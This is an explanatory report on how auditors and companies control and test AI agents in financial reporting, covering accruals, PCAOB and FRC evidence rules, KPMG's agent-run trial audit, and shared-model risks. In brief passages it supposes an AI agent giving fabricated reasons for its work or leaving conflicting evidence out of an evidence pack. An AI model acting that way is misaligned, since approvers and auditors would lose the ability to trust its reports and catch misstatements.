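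For uses with a significant impact, COSO also wants logs of outputs, system messages (the standing instructions to the model), parameters and plugins. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises management to agree early with its internal and external auditors on what evidence will be enough. This is sensible because management can't later recreate logs that the software didn't keep.

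COSO's guidance is not binding. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) notes that it is neither a formally issued framework nor an update to COSO's 2013 framework. A company can ignore the definition of reliance without breaking any rule, but it still needs evidence that its controls work, and the definition is a good way to find where that evidence is missing.

### Relevant evidence

The PCAOB sets the binding requirements for audits of US public companies. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, requires evidence to be relevant to the claim the auditor is testing. Management makes five kinds of claim, called assertions, when it presents its accounts. The table applies them to the consulting accrual.

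| Assertion | Question for the auditor | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | Did the consultants do the work? | Timesheets and delivered reports |
| Completeness | Did the company leave out other work? | Contracts and later invoices with no matching accrual |
| Valuation or allocation | Is $100,000 the right amount for this period? | The fee, the hours worked and the hours still expected |
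| Rights and obligations | Does the company owe the money? | The signed contract |
| Presentation and disclosure | Is the amount on the right line? | Account codes and the notes to the accounts |

Evidence can be relevant to one assertion but not another. An auditor who starts from the list of recorded accruals may find some that are too high but can't find one that is missing. To look for missing accruals, the auditor can start from the invoices that arrive in January and February.

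The PCAOB also makes the relevance of evidence depend on its timing and level of detail. A timesheet report that stops on 15 December provides no evidence of hours worked in the last two weeks of the year, and a total for all the firm's projects can't support an accrual for one of them.

### Reliable evidence

Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else. If a document has been converted into electronic form, such as an invoice that an AI model has turned into a row of data, its reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. The auditor also has to consider the effect of any disclaimers that an outside party attaches to its evidence. For example, an AI vendor might supply an accuracy report but accept no responsibility for its use in accounting.

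The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in document authentication, but they must change their procedures or add new ones if there are signs that a document is not authentic. In City AM's *AI-enhanced deception*, James Polson, an audit partner at Deloitte, said that advances in AI increase the risk of falsified evidence. Rakesh Shaunak, who runs the UK accounting firm MHA, said he had not seen a widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying false data, but that finance teams increasingly use AI to draft explanations and technical papers, including early assessments of accounting treatment. An auditor might therefore receive a well-argued paper that nobody at the company has thought through.

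When the company's agent chooses the documents, extracts the amounts and writes the summary, the evidence pack as a whole is information produced by the company. This is true even if the pack contains a supplier's invoices and the model runs on a vendor's servers. The auditor has to test the pack's accuracy and completeness and decide whether it is detailed enough.

Completeness is harder to check than accuracy. Every number in the pack may be correct even though the agent has missed a contract amendment that raises the fee, so the auditor has to search the company's files for documents that are not in the pack.

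| Item | Source | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary and calculation | Company | Recalculate the amount and trace each input to its source |
| Project manager's 55 percent | Company | Ask for the hours behind it and compare them with the work delivered |
| Consulting firm's invoices in PDF | Outside, through the company | Check whether the company changed them |
| Statement that the firm sends straight to the auditor | Outside, directly | Compare it with the pack, bearing in mind that the firm gains from a high figure |

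Asking company staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. An AI agent's stated reasons are even weaker evidence, because they may be fabricated.

The manager's 55 percent also conflicts with the timesheets. Under *AS 1105*, the auditor has to resolve inconsistent evidence and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. An agent that leaves that figure out of the pack would hide the inconsistency from both the approver and the auditor.

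### Paragraph .10A

In June 2024 the PCAOB adopted a new paragraph, .10A, for information that a company receives from outside in electronic form and gives to its auditor. Examples are cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders. The auditor has to:

- understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes;
- test whether the company changed the information and what effect that had, or test the controls over receiving, storing and processing it.

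The paragraph first applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For calendar-year companies, that means the 2026 accounts, which auditors will finish examining in early 2027. The paragraph is part of a set of amendments on analysing electronic information with software. The amendments do not address AI specifically, according to CalCPA, California's professional body for accountants.

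In July 2025, before paragraph .10A took effect, the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents auditors of US public companies, asked the PCAOB to delay that paragraph alone by one year. It argued that the requirement was unclear and that some readings of it would bring significant cost without a matching benefit (CAQ, 2025). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had encouraged the board in August 2024 to publish guidance, but none had appeared.

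The PCAOB kept the date but made the testing requirement easier to meet. Its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), issued on 18 September, lets auditors skip the separate test if they conclude that there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. They must still understand the source and the company's process. On 1 October the PCAOB's staff published *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025), which presents three cases.

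| Case | Information from the company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many small operating expenses, lower risk | Vendor invoices in PDF, stored as received | The auditor needs no separate test |
| Revenue, moderate risk | A bank's feed of cash receipts, converted for the ledger software | The auditor compares a selection with bank statements or tests the controls |
| Income tax, lower risk | Tax rates that staff typed into a company system | The auditor already compares the rates with the tax authorities' websites, which is enough |

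These examples answer much of the objection about cost, at least for small routine invoices. They do not deal with AI, but the difference between the first two is useful for a company that has an agent read its invoices. If the auditor uses the original PDFs, and the company's process leaves them unchanged, the case resembles the first example. If the auditor uses amounts the agent extracted, the company has processed the information, and the case is closer to the bank feed. The auditor's work is easier if the company keeps every original, because an auditor who has only the extracted data may have nothing to compare it with.

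Paragraph .10A is about changes the company made, so it does not address a supplier's invoice that reaches the auditor unaltered but charges for work nobody did.

### Three ways to test the estimate

Under *AS 2501*, the PCAOB's standard on estimates, the auditor can use one or more of three approaches: testing how the company arrived at the figure, developing an independent expectation, or looking at events after the closing date. The international standard, ISA 540 (Revised), has the same three approaches.

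To test the company's process, the auditor examines the method, the data and the significant assumptions. The $100,000 accrual and the $210,000 already invoiced total $310,000, or 51.7 percent of the $600,000 fee. The timesheets, including the late week, support 51 percent, and the manager's estimate is 55 percent. Nothing in the pack supports 51.7 percent, so the auditor has to ask where it came from. If the controller rounded up $99,000, the midpoint of the agent's range, then no one chose a method for the estimate.

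The auditor could develop an independent expectation by getting the hours worked to date from the consulting firm and estimating the total hours the project will need. Suppose the firm confirms 2,550 hours to date, and the evidence supports a total of 4,900 to 5,100.

| Total hours expected | Share complete | Value of work done | Accrual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,100 | 50% | $300,000 | $90,000 |
| 4,900 | 52% | About $312,000 | About $102,000 |

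The recorded $100,000 falls inside this range. If the company had recorded $110,000, the auditor would treat the $8,000 above the top of the range as a misstatement. The auditor can't widen the range to make a doubtful figure acceptable, because evidence has to support the whole range.

The $95,000 invoice is an event after the closing date. It is good evidence only if it covers the work done by 31 December and nothing later. An invoice for work up to 15 January would include two weeks that belong to the new year. On a fixed-fee project, the firm may bill when it reaches agreed stages, so an invoice may not show how much work the firm had done by 31 December. If no invoice arrives before the audit ends, the auditor has to use one of the other approaches.

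An auditor can use an independent expectation or a later invoice to support the amount without knowing how the agent works. Neither shows whether the controller reviewed the draft. How the agent works matters more when the auditor tests the company's process, because that includes testing the agent's choice of documents and method.

ISA 540 requires the auditor to test controls when checks on the amounts alone can't provide enough evidence. This might happen if an AI agent calculates 50,000 small accruals from electronic usage data and no paper record exists. The standard also requires the auditor to review how earlier estimates turned out. If 11 of last year's 12 project accruals were too low, the auditor should suspect the method or the people applying it, even if each difference was small.

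In August 2026, IAASB (2026) proposed changes to its international standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures. The changes include a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for judging relevance and reliability. The board decided against rules for particular technologies. Comments are due by 15 December 2026. Under its updated work plan, the board aims to complete a review of how ISA 540 works in practice by the last quarter of 2026 and to finalize the proposed standards in late 2027.

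### Testing the controller's review

An auditor usually starts with a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the ledger with the same documents and software the staff use. For the consulting accrual, the auditor would look at the contract and timesheets, the agent's run, the draft, the controller's approval and the posted entry. At each point, the auditor asks the person responsible what they do and what they would do if something looked wrong.

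A controller will probably be more careful with an auditor in the room. *AS 1105* notes this problem and adds that observation covers only the moment when it happens. The auditor therefore also needs records from the rest of the year.

An approval stamp shows only that somebody clicked a button. Better evidence of review would be the controller's own calculation, a question to the project manager, or a draft sent back with a reason. The auditor should also ask how large a difference would have led the controller to investigate. If the threshold was $50,000, the review was too imprecise to choose between $78,000 and $120,000. A company that has measured how often its approvers catch errors can offer those rates as further evidence.

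The auditor can repeat the review for a sample of accruals, starting from the source documents. If the auditor finds a wrong basis that the controller approved, the control failed for that item. If everything is correct, the auditor still needs evidence that the controller did the review, since the drafts may have been correct already.

The auditor also has to test access to the ledger, and can use the company's own tests after checking that they covered every route into it.

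The sample is harder to choose when the model or prompt changes during the year. For example, a company might make ten project accruals a month, replace the model on 1 September and rewrite the prompt on 1 November.

| Period | Agent's version | Accruals | Share of a proportional sample of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to August | Old model, old prompt | 80 | 17 |
| September and October | New model, old prompt | 20 | 4 |
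| November and December | New model, new prompt | 20 | 4 |

Only four items come from the version that prepared the year-end accruals, the ones that appear on the annual balance sheet. The auditor would do better to take more items from the last two months. Management also needs evidence about each version if it relies on the AI output.

Once an auditor has established that an ordinary automated control works, *AS 2201* allows later audits to confirm that the program has not changed instead of testing it again, provided that the controls over program changes are sound. This approach suits programs that always give the same output for the same input, but it is a poor fit for an AI agent, because the agent's output can vary even if the company changes nothing, and its vendor may update the model.

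Management may not know about all the AI the company uses. CAQ's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026) warns of "invisible AI" inside ledger software and of employees who use unapproved tools. Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* reports that Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, asked in June 2026 whether management understands the AI in its suppliers' services and what assurance the suppliers give. Software vendors often provide a report on their controls by their own auditor. The company's auditor should check that this report covers the AI feature and the period being audited.

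### When a second run gives a different answer

Auditors often test a control by performing it again. Repeating a fixed calculation with the same inputs gives the same answer, but a language model chooses each piece of text partly by chance, so two runs on the same documents may differ. Lowering the randomness reduces this variation but may not remove it, because small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic can change which word the model chooses.

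Changes in the data or the model often matter more. Suppose the agent ran on 31 December, when one week of timesheets was missing, and calculated $78,000 from the hours. By February the missing week is in the folder, and the same agent calculates $96,000. The new figure is better, but the auditor can't tell from it what the controller saw in December. The vendor may also have withdrawn the old model.

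For this reason, the company has to keep the documents as the agent read them, along with the prompt, the model version, the settings and the output. With those records, the auditor can check the original calculation without running the model.

A matching rerun is not proof either, because the agent may repeat its mistake.

The records show what happened in one run. To judge whether the AI is generally dependable, companies can test outcomes instead of the model's inner workings, as Financial Executives International (FEI), a US association of senior finance staff, recommends. FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* lists four approaches, and COSO lists the same four plus validation by an outside party.

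| Approach | Example for accruals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | An accountant prepares some accruals again from the source documents | Takes time, and people miss errors |
| Performance testing | The agent works on past accruals with known answers | Old cases may not resemble new ones |
| Comparison between models | Another model, or a fixed formula, calculates the same amount | Models can share a mistake |
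| Monitoring | Software compares accruals with later invoices and looks for drift | Finds errors after posting |
| Outside validation | An independent firm tests the system | May not cover the company's own data or latest version |

Performance testing gives the clearest number. If the agent gets 6 of 300 past accruals wrong, its measured error rate is 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be almost 4 percent. The result applies only to the version tested. Corporate controllers and chief accounting officers developed FEI's approach with input from academics, so it probably reflects what companies can manage. Auditors have to decide independently whether that is enough. KPMG adds that confidence scores, logs and accuracy dashboards also need validation.

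COSO suggests that companies may in future judge AI by tolerances, such as an acceptable error rate, instead of pass or fail. This makes sense for a system whose answers vary. But a company that accepts that an agent is wrong 2 percent of the time still needs the review that is supposed to catch those cases, so a tolerance would not excuse the controller who read only the summary.

### Who certifies the accounts

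Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material misstatement and the financial statements fairly present the company's position. They also take responsibility for the company's controls and confirm that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious deficiencies in them and any fraud by people with a significant role in them. An executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the Act's requirements faces up to 20 years in prison.

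The certification doesn't require the chief financial officer to read every accrual. But an executive has a weak basis for signing the statement about controls without knowing that controllers approve AI drafts based on summaries of those drafts.

On 3 December 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on AI in financial reporting, which he called "super intelligence". According to Sabah's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), the statement makes management responsible for the financial statements and bars it from transferring that responsibility to technology suppliers. 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026) reports that the same applies to the effectiveness of internal control. Existing laws and control frameworks still apply. Hohl said companies mostly use AI for tasks such as accounting research and document review, though some have begun to use it in the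 close and in their controls.

The statement follows the approach Dusza described in June, when he said the technology was changing too fast for detailed rules and that staff might issue reminders instead. This leaves companies free to design their own controls, but they can't point to an official checklist if a control fails.

### How serious is a control failure?

Auditors grade a control failure as a deficiency, a significant deficiency or a material weakness. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. The grade depends on how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be, so the $5,000 difference on the consulting accrual does little to determine the grade.

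Suppose materiality is $500,000, and the controller approved 40 project accruals totalling $4 million from their summaries. If every accrual were wrong by 12.5 percent in the same direction, the total error would be $500,000, which is material. Agents often choose the wrong basis for an accrual, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that an error this large might occur. If the accruals totalled only $300,000, they could not be overstated by a material amount, but they could still be understated by more than $500,000.

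Another control may reduce the severity. Suppose the finance director compares each of the 40 accruals with the project's budget and investigates every difference above $10,000. Even if all the remaining differences were in the same direction, they would total at most $400,000, which is below materiality. With a threshold of $50,000, as much as $2 million could go uninvestigated. The auditor has to test this second control before giving the company credit for it, and someone or something other than the agent has to produce the budget.

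Management cannot call its controls effective if they have even one material weakness, and an auditor who gives an opinion on those controls must make it adverse. The auditor can still give a clean opinion on the financial statements if they do enough other work on the amounts.

Companies may fix an AI problem without considering whether their controls were deficient. KPMG advises them to consider this when a problem leads to a change in the AI. In COSO's example of the supplier that switched to quarterly billing, the unnamed company's variance analysis worked, but the company still had to add new checks, which suggests that its earlier controls had a gap. COSO does not rate the severity of the failure. Public disclosures can also be hard to interpret, since a company might report an ineffective review of journal entries without mentioning that an AI system drafted them.

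Fewer companies may need an auditor's opinion on their controls under a rule the SEC proposed in May 2026. The requirement now generally applies to companies whose publicly traded shares are worth at least $75 million, according to Mondaq's *The SEC’s Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. The proposal would limit it to companies above $2 billion that have also been filing reports for at least five years. The SEC estimates that about 81 percent of reporting companies would fall outside the top category, though they make up only about 6.5 percent of the market by value, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. CAQ's council of audit committee members called the auditor's opinion an important protection for investors and the proposed threshold too broad.

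The SEC is putting more resources into enforcement. On 5 August 2026 it announced a unit that will handle accounting and financial reporting cases and examine internal controls, according to Mondaq's *SEC Announces Dedicated Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit*.

Under the proposed exemption, executives would still have to certify that they had evaluated the company's controls, and the financial statements would still be audited. But the auditor could accept the $100,000 accrual based on the later invoice, without ever testing the controller's review. The executives would then have less outside evidence about whether anyone had read the timesheets when they certified.

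## How auditors divide work between AI agents and themselves

Audit firms now have agents of their own that gather evidence and draft conclusions. In a 2026 trial code-named Project Exponential, KPMG's UK firm ran more than 100 of them on the financial statements of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized London-listed companies. KPMG's accountants audited the same company conventionally in parallel, and the firm did not rely on the trial when it signed the actual audit opinion, according to a Financial Times article that The Irish Times carried in November.

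KPMG built the agents in four months with a team that included two partners, a director, senior managers and junior staff. It hasn't disclosed the team's exact size.

| Part of the trial audit | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Suggested next steps | Set the objectives and supplied information about the business and earlier audits |
| Evidence | Gathered, analysed and documented data | Checked the work periodically |
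| Conclusions | Drafted conclusions and observations | Challenged the drafts and finalised the opinion |
| Sign-off | None | An audit partner signed the trial audit |

Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said the agents went much deeper than the regular team in several cases and sometimes asked "better questions". In one area a person had to intervene because an agent had failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents.

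This account comes from KPMG, which hopes to sell AI-based audits. The firm gave only a high-level overview to the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, and had not answered a request for details when ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* appeared. KPMG hasn't said how many misstatements each team found or how many of the agents' questions were unproductive. An agent's question about a lease is better than the accountants' if the answer changes the accounts or the audit plan, and nobody outside KPMG can tell how often that happened. A stronger test would be to plant errors in a copy of the company's records and count how many each team found.

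KPMG plans to extend the trial to up to 20 larger audits. Burnet said the technology was not yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits and few companies had clean enough data. PwC has also run several parallel audits to test AI without relying on it.

Agents already do narrower work in real audits. In April 2025, KPMG (2025) announced agents that help auditors test expenses and accrued expenses and search for unrecorded liabilities. The agents run on a platform that more than 95,000 auditors use. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to test advanced AI agents in next phase for audits* describes a planned pilot of agents that choose and launch other agents.

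### Three risks in the UK guidance

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published in March, groups the risks to audit quality under three headings.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| The output is deficient | An auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and out-of-date facts in it distort the result |
| Someone misuses a sound output | A tool correctly summarises the leases in a set of contracts, and the auditor takes this for a summary of everything in them |
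| The firm's method breaks auditing standards | The method treats a tool's result as stronger evidence than it is |

Systems with many agents can produce deficient outputs even when each agent makes only small errors, because later agents may build on those errors. The agent in charge can also lose track of its task. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running system may repeatedly summarize its record of the work. If one of those summaries changes "find accruals that are too low" to "check accruals", later agents will do a different job from the one the auditor assigned.

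The FRC describes four ways to mitigate deficient outputs: system design, certification (the firm's testing of the tool before use), staff training and rules, and human review. A firm can do less of one if it does more of another. For example, if a tool has done consistently well in tests, its outputs may need less review. If auditors write their own prompts, the firm's tests are less informative, so the outputs need more review. A firm may accept a higher risk of deficient outputs if the AI procedure would still reduce the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion by more than the alternatives would.

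That last point is reasonable, but the guidance sets no error rates, so two firms could test the same tool and require very different amounts of review.

### The contract-review example

In one of the FRC's two worked examples, a hypothetical firm uses AI to choose which sales contracts to test when it audits revenue. The tool works as follows:

1. Software splits the contracts into passages and gives each a fixed identifier.
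2. A language model extracts passages that may indicate risk and cites their identifiers.
3. The tool records clear indicators, such as a refund term or a contract length over a set limit.
4. For indicators that need judgement, such as whether control passes to the customer over time, the model evaluates the passages using a separate prompt for each indicator.
5. A calculator combines the indicators into a risk score for each contract.
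6. Contracts above a threshold become the sample, and the auditor tests them.

The model is instructed to ask a person when it isn't confident about what to extract or how to evaluate it. The auditor can see which indicators put a contract in the sample.

The table applies this to three example contracts. A refund right scores 2 points, a term of more than five years scores 1, and an uncertain variable fee scores 3. The tool selects contracts that score 4 or more.

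| Contract | What it contains | What the tool finds | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refund right, variable fee | Both | 5 | The auditor tests it |
| B | Refund right, long term | Both | 3 | Not selected |
| C | Refund right, variable fee | Refund right only | 2 | Not selected, though it should have scored 5 |

Contract C is the difficult case. The firm's method does not require anyone to check the tool's classification of each contract. The auditor reviews whether the list as a whole fits what they know about the company, and a missing contract would be easy to overlook. The firm's confidence therefore depends mainly on its tests before deployment, which the FRC calls a good proxy for performance in real use. The tests are a good proxy only if the company's contracts resemble the ones tested.

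The FRC wants auditors to watch for signs of unexpected risk in the unselected contracts while they test the selected ones. This seems a weak safeguard, since an auditor may learn nothing about contract C from testing contract A. The auditor could also read a random sample of contracts below the threshold, a step the example does not include. If the tool had scored all 60 contracts in such a sample correctly, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that it had wrongly scored fewer than 5 percent of all the contracts below the threshold.

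The other example requires more human work, because the auditor has to read a company's board minutes even though a tool summarises them. The hypothetical firm considered a more complex system that might need less review, but doubted that current models could consistently produce good enough summaries.

Accountants have criticised what the guidance leaves out. In *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, Daniel Clark complained that the guidance confines automation bias, people's tendency to trust machine output, to one paragraph. The term appears in several places, but where the guidance mentions "strategies for avoiding it", it doesn't explain them. Clark also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, and his colleague Ian Pay pointed out that smaller firms lack the specialist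 teams the guidance assumes.

### What counts as a test of details in the US

The PCAOB's 2024 amendments on technology-assisted analysis, which also introduced paragraph .10A, address the kind of evidence a procedure provides. In a test of details, the auditor performs procedures on individual items in an account. In an analytical procedure, the auditor compares recorded amounts with expectations based on other data, and generally looks at individual items only to investigate a significant difference.

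Auditors have to know whether a procedure is a test of details, because US standards require such tests for significant risks, meaning risks that need special attention. For example, an auditor who considers a company's delivery costs a significant risk must perform tests of details on them.

| The agent's work | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Predicts December's delivery cost from the number of parcels and compares it with the ledger | An analytical procedure, not enough alone |
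| Compares every delivery charge with the carrier's invoice and the delivery record | A test of details, if the comparison addresses the risk |
| Ranks all delivery charges by how unusual they are | A way to choose items; the auditor still has to examine evidence for them |

An auditor can use one analysis for two purposes, such as identifying risks and testing amounts, but the analysis has to achieve the objective of each. The ranking in the last row might identify risks well but provide little evidence that any charge is correct.

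The amendments also cover what happens after software analyses a full population and picks out items that meet the auditor's criteria. When the auditor investigates those items, they have to consider whether the items:

- contradict the evidence behind the original risk assessment;
- point to a risk that nobody had identified;
- are misstatements, or show that a control is deficient;
- give some other reason to change the risk assessment or the audit plan.

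Suppose the agent compares 60,000 delivery charges with their documents and 300 don't match. The auditor finds that the invoices for 240 of them arrived in January, and checks the charges against those invoices. Another 50 use an old price list, which may mean that the company's control over price changes failed. The last 10 have no delivery record, and management says the drivers forgot to scan the parcels. The auditor needs evidence for that explanation too, such as a signed receipt from the customer.

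Raising the tolerance until only 20 charges fail to match would save time, but the auditor needs a reason for the new tolerance that doesn't depend on the length of the list.

The 59,700 matches also warrant some caution because, as the FRC points out, the result for each item may be less conclusive when AI covers a whole population than it would be in traditional testing. A person testing 60 charges might notice that a carrier's invoice looks odd and phone the carrier. An agent that compares three numbers for each of 60,000 charges covers far more of them but does not check whether the invoices are real.

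### The international standard, ISA 500

Auditors outside the US mostly follow international standards or national versions of them. The IAASB proposed a revision of ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, in August 2026. It is still open for comment, so audits of 2026 accounts will use the existing text. The draft emphasizes the intended purpose of a procedure more, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). That seems useful for AI tools, because the same ranking of entries can serve one purpose well and another badly.

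The IAASB is publishing guides on how firms should manage the quality of AI tools. The first, from November 2026, defines these tools and divides responsibilities between the firm and the team on each audit. Guides on testing before use, oversight during an audit and monitoring afterwards should follow in 2027. The guides explain existing standards and add no requirements.

### What a partner's signature should mean

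The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that the human auditor is always accountable under UK rules. The law firm DAC Beachcroft advises that using AI does not reduce auditors' duties under auditing standards, professional regulation or common law. Richard Moriarty, the FRC's chief executive, said in City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief* that the regulator's role is to regulate accountable people, not algorithms.

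These rules determine who is accountable for a bad audit. They give partners a strong reason to be careful, but a partner can be fully accountable for work that no person examined. Mark Babington, who is in charge of regulatory standards at the FRC, told the Financial Times that auditors must also be able to explain how they used the technology, challenge its outputs and stand behind the evidence.

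A partner can't do this by reading everything. If each of 100 agents drafted 50 conclusions, reading all 5,000 at five minutes each would take 417 hours. Burnet said that KPMG's system records the agents' work with documents down to individual characters and timestamps. Such a log is useful for tracing a particular conclusion, but it's too long to read through and doesn't record what a person reviewed.

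In a conventional audit, partners do not read everything. They rely on managers, who review the work of junior staff. But junior auditors tend to make different mistakes from one another, while copies of an AI agent may all make the same one. A partner can also ask either a junior auditor or an agent why it accepted an invoice, but the agent's answer may not be the real reason.

For the signature to mean more than legal responsibility, the partner, with the audit team, should at least have examined the following:

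| What to examine | Question |
|---|---|
| The tasks given to the agents | Did any material account or risk go unassigned? |
| Test results for this version of the tool | How often does it miss the kind of error that matters at this company? |
| Source documents for the main judgements | Would the partner reach the same conclusion without the agent's summary? |
| Contrary evidence and the exceptions the agents closed | Did an agent dismiss something for a bad reason? |
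| A sample of work that raised no issue | Is "no exceptions" believable? |

This takes 50 hours, much less than 417. That allows three hours for each of ten major judgements, 15 minutes for each of 40 closed exceptions and ten minutes for each of 60 clean items. The partner should take the ten judgements and can leave much of the rest to managers. For the consulting accrual, the partner should be able to explain to an inspector why $100,000 is acceptable, starting from the contract and the hours worked.

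A well-tested, narrow AI tool that follows a workflow people designed, such as the one for contract review, may need no more checking than a spreadsheet, whose work nobody asks a partner to re-perform. That level of checking is much harder to justify for agents that decide their own next steps, because the firm can't test every path they might take.

Auditors also face pressure to spend less time on review. KPMG International has negotiated lower fees with its own auditor by arguing that AI will make the work cheaper, though KPMG declined to say whether savings from AI would lower its clients' fees.

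Regulators have little evidence so far about what partners examine. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, reports that FRC inspections have not caught up with AI in audit files, partly because inspections run a year behind and partly because firms first used generative AI for general office tasks. The FRC planned to review the use of AI at eight large UK firms later in 2026.

### When the auditor's agent gives advice

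An agent that reads all of a company's contracts and payments will find things that have nothing to do with the audit, such as a cheaper carrier. On 16 November 2026 the FRC published guidance, *Ethics and Technology*, on when sharing such findings threatens an auditor's independence. The risk is greater when the work behind a finding is not part of the audit, according to Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*. The guidance names four threats, as reported by Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*:

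- Management: the auditor's suggestions give it a part in running the company.
- Self-review: the auditor later has to audit the results of its own work. This could happen if the company adopted an accrual formula that the auditor's agent had suggested.
- Self-interest: the auditor seems to be showing off its technology to win future work, particularly if the company has nothing similar.
- Familiarity: regular advice on unrelated topics makes the auditor look too close to management.

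The guidance does not ban AI or add any requirements. Auditors still have to report significant findings and control deficiencies when a standard requires it, and doing so does not threaten their independence. If the agent finds 40 contracts without accruals, the auditor can tell the company. The auditor would need to think more carefully before advising the company on renegotiating those contracts. Auditors don't have to write a formal analysis for every insight.

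The FRC also considers cases where an auditor gives management access to its technology. According to a report described in Accounting Today's *New technology means new ethical dilemmas for accountants*, a conflict could arise if a company analyses its data with its audit firm's tools and the firm then audits the same data. The auditor would be less likely to notice an error made by its own tool.

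### When the company and the auditor use the same model

The same problem can arise without any deal between the company and its auditor, if both buy software that runs on the same AI model. Suppose a maintenance contract costs $1,000 a day, but a schedule at the back raises the price by 8 percent from January. The company's agent misses the schedule and accrues $31,000 for January. The auditor's agent reads the same contract, makes the same mistake and calculates $31,000 as what is meant to be an independent expectation. The two figures agree, so the auditor sees strong support for an accrual that should be $33,480.

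Across 300 similar contracts, the $2,480 difference would total $744,000, which is material. The auditor may also use the same model for other clients, so a single flaw in it could affect many audits in the same year.

It's hard to say how common this overlap is. UC Today's *KPMG’s AI Productivity System Goes Global* reports that KPMG's platform for coordinating agents, which supports its audit system, runs on Microsoft Foundry. Many companies also build agents with Microsoft's tools, and Hyde reports in *KPMG deploys Microsoft Agent 365 and Copilot across its global workforce* that KPMG helps clients do so. A company and its auditor could share a platform but use different models, since one platform can run many. But only a few developers make the leading models, and the company and the auditor may not know which model they are using. Clark notes that most AI tools in audits are features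 added to existing products.

The FRC's March guidance discusses a related case, in which one model reviews another's work inside an audit firm. It says different models may have different capabilities and biases, so an independent one can find errors the original missed. Even the same model can give a meaningful review if its instructions set different priorities. In the maintenance example, an instruction to look for price changes might well lead the auditor's agent to the schedule. That instruction would help less if the model had found the schedule but misapplied the accounting rule. A different model won't catch every error either, because models from different developers made the same error on Mercor's accounting test.

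The most reliable protection is evidence that doesn't depend on either agent's reading of the contract. A January invoice for $33,480 or a statement that the supplier sends directly to the auditor would expose the error. A recalculation by ordinary software would not expose it if it started from the $1,000 the agent extracted. For large contracts, a person on the audit team should read the terms before seeing either agent's figure.

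The auditor should also ask at the start of the audit which models and versions the company uses. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the American Institute of CPAs advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, so the question fits into work auditors should already be doing. If the company's models overlap with the auditor's own, the auditor can run its agent on documents that the company's agent misread in earlier months and count how many of the errors it repeats.
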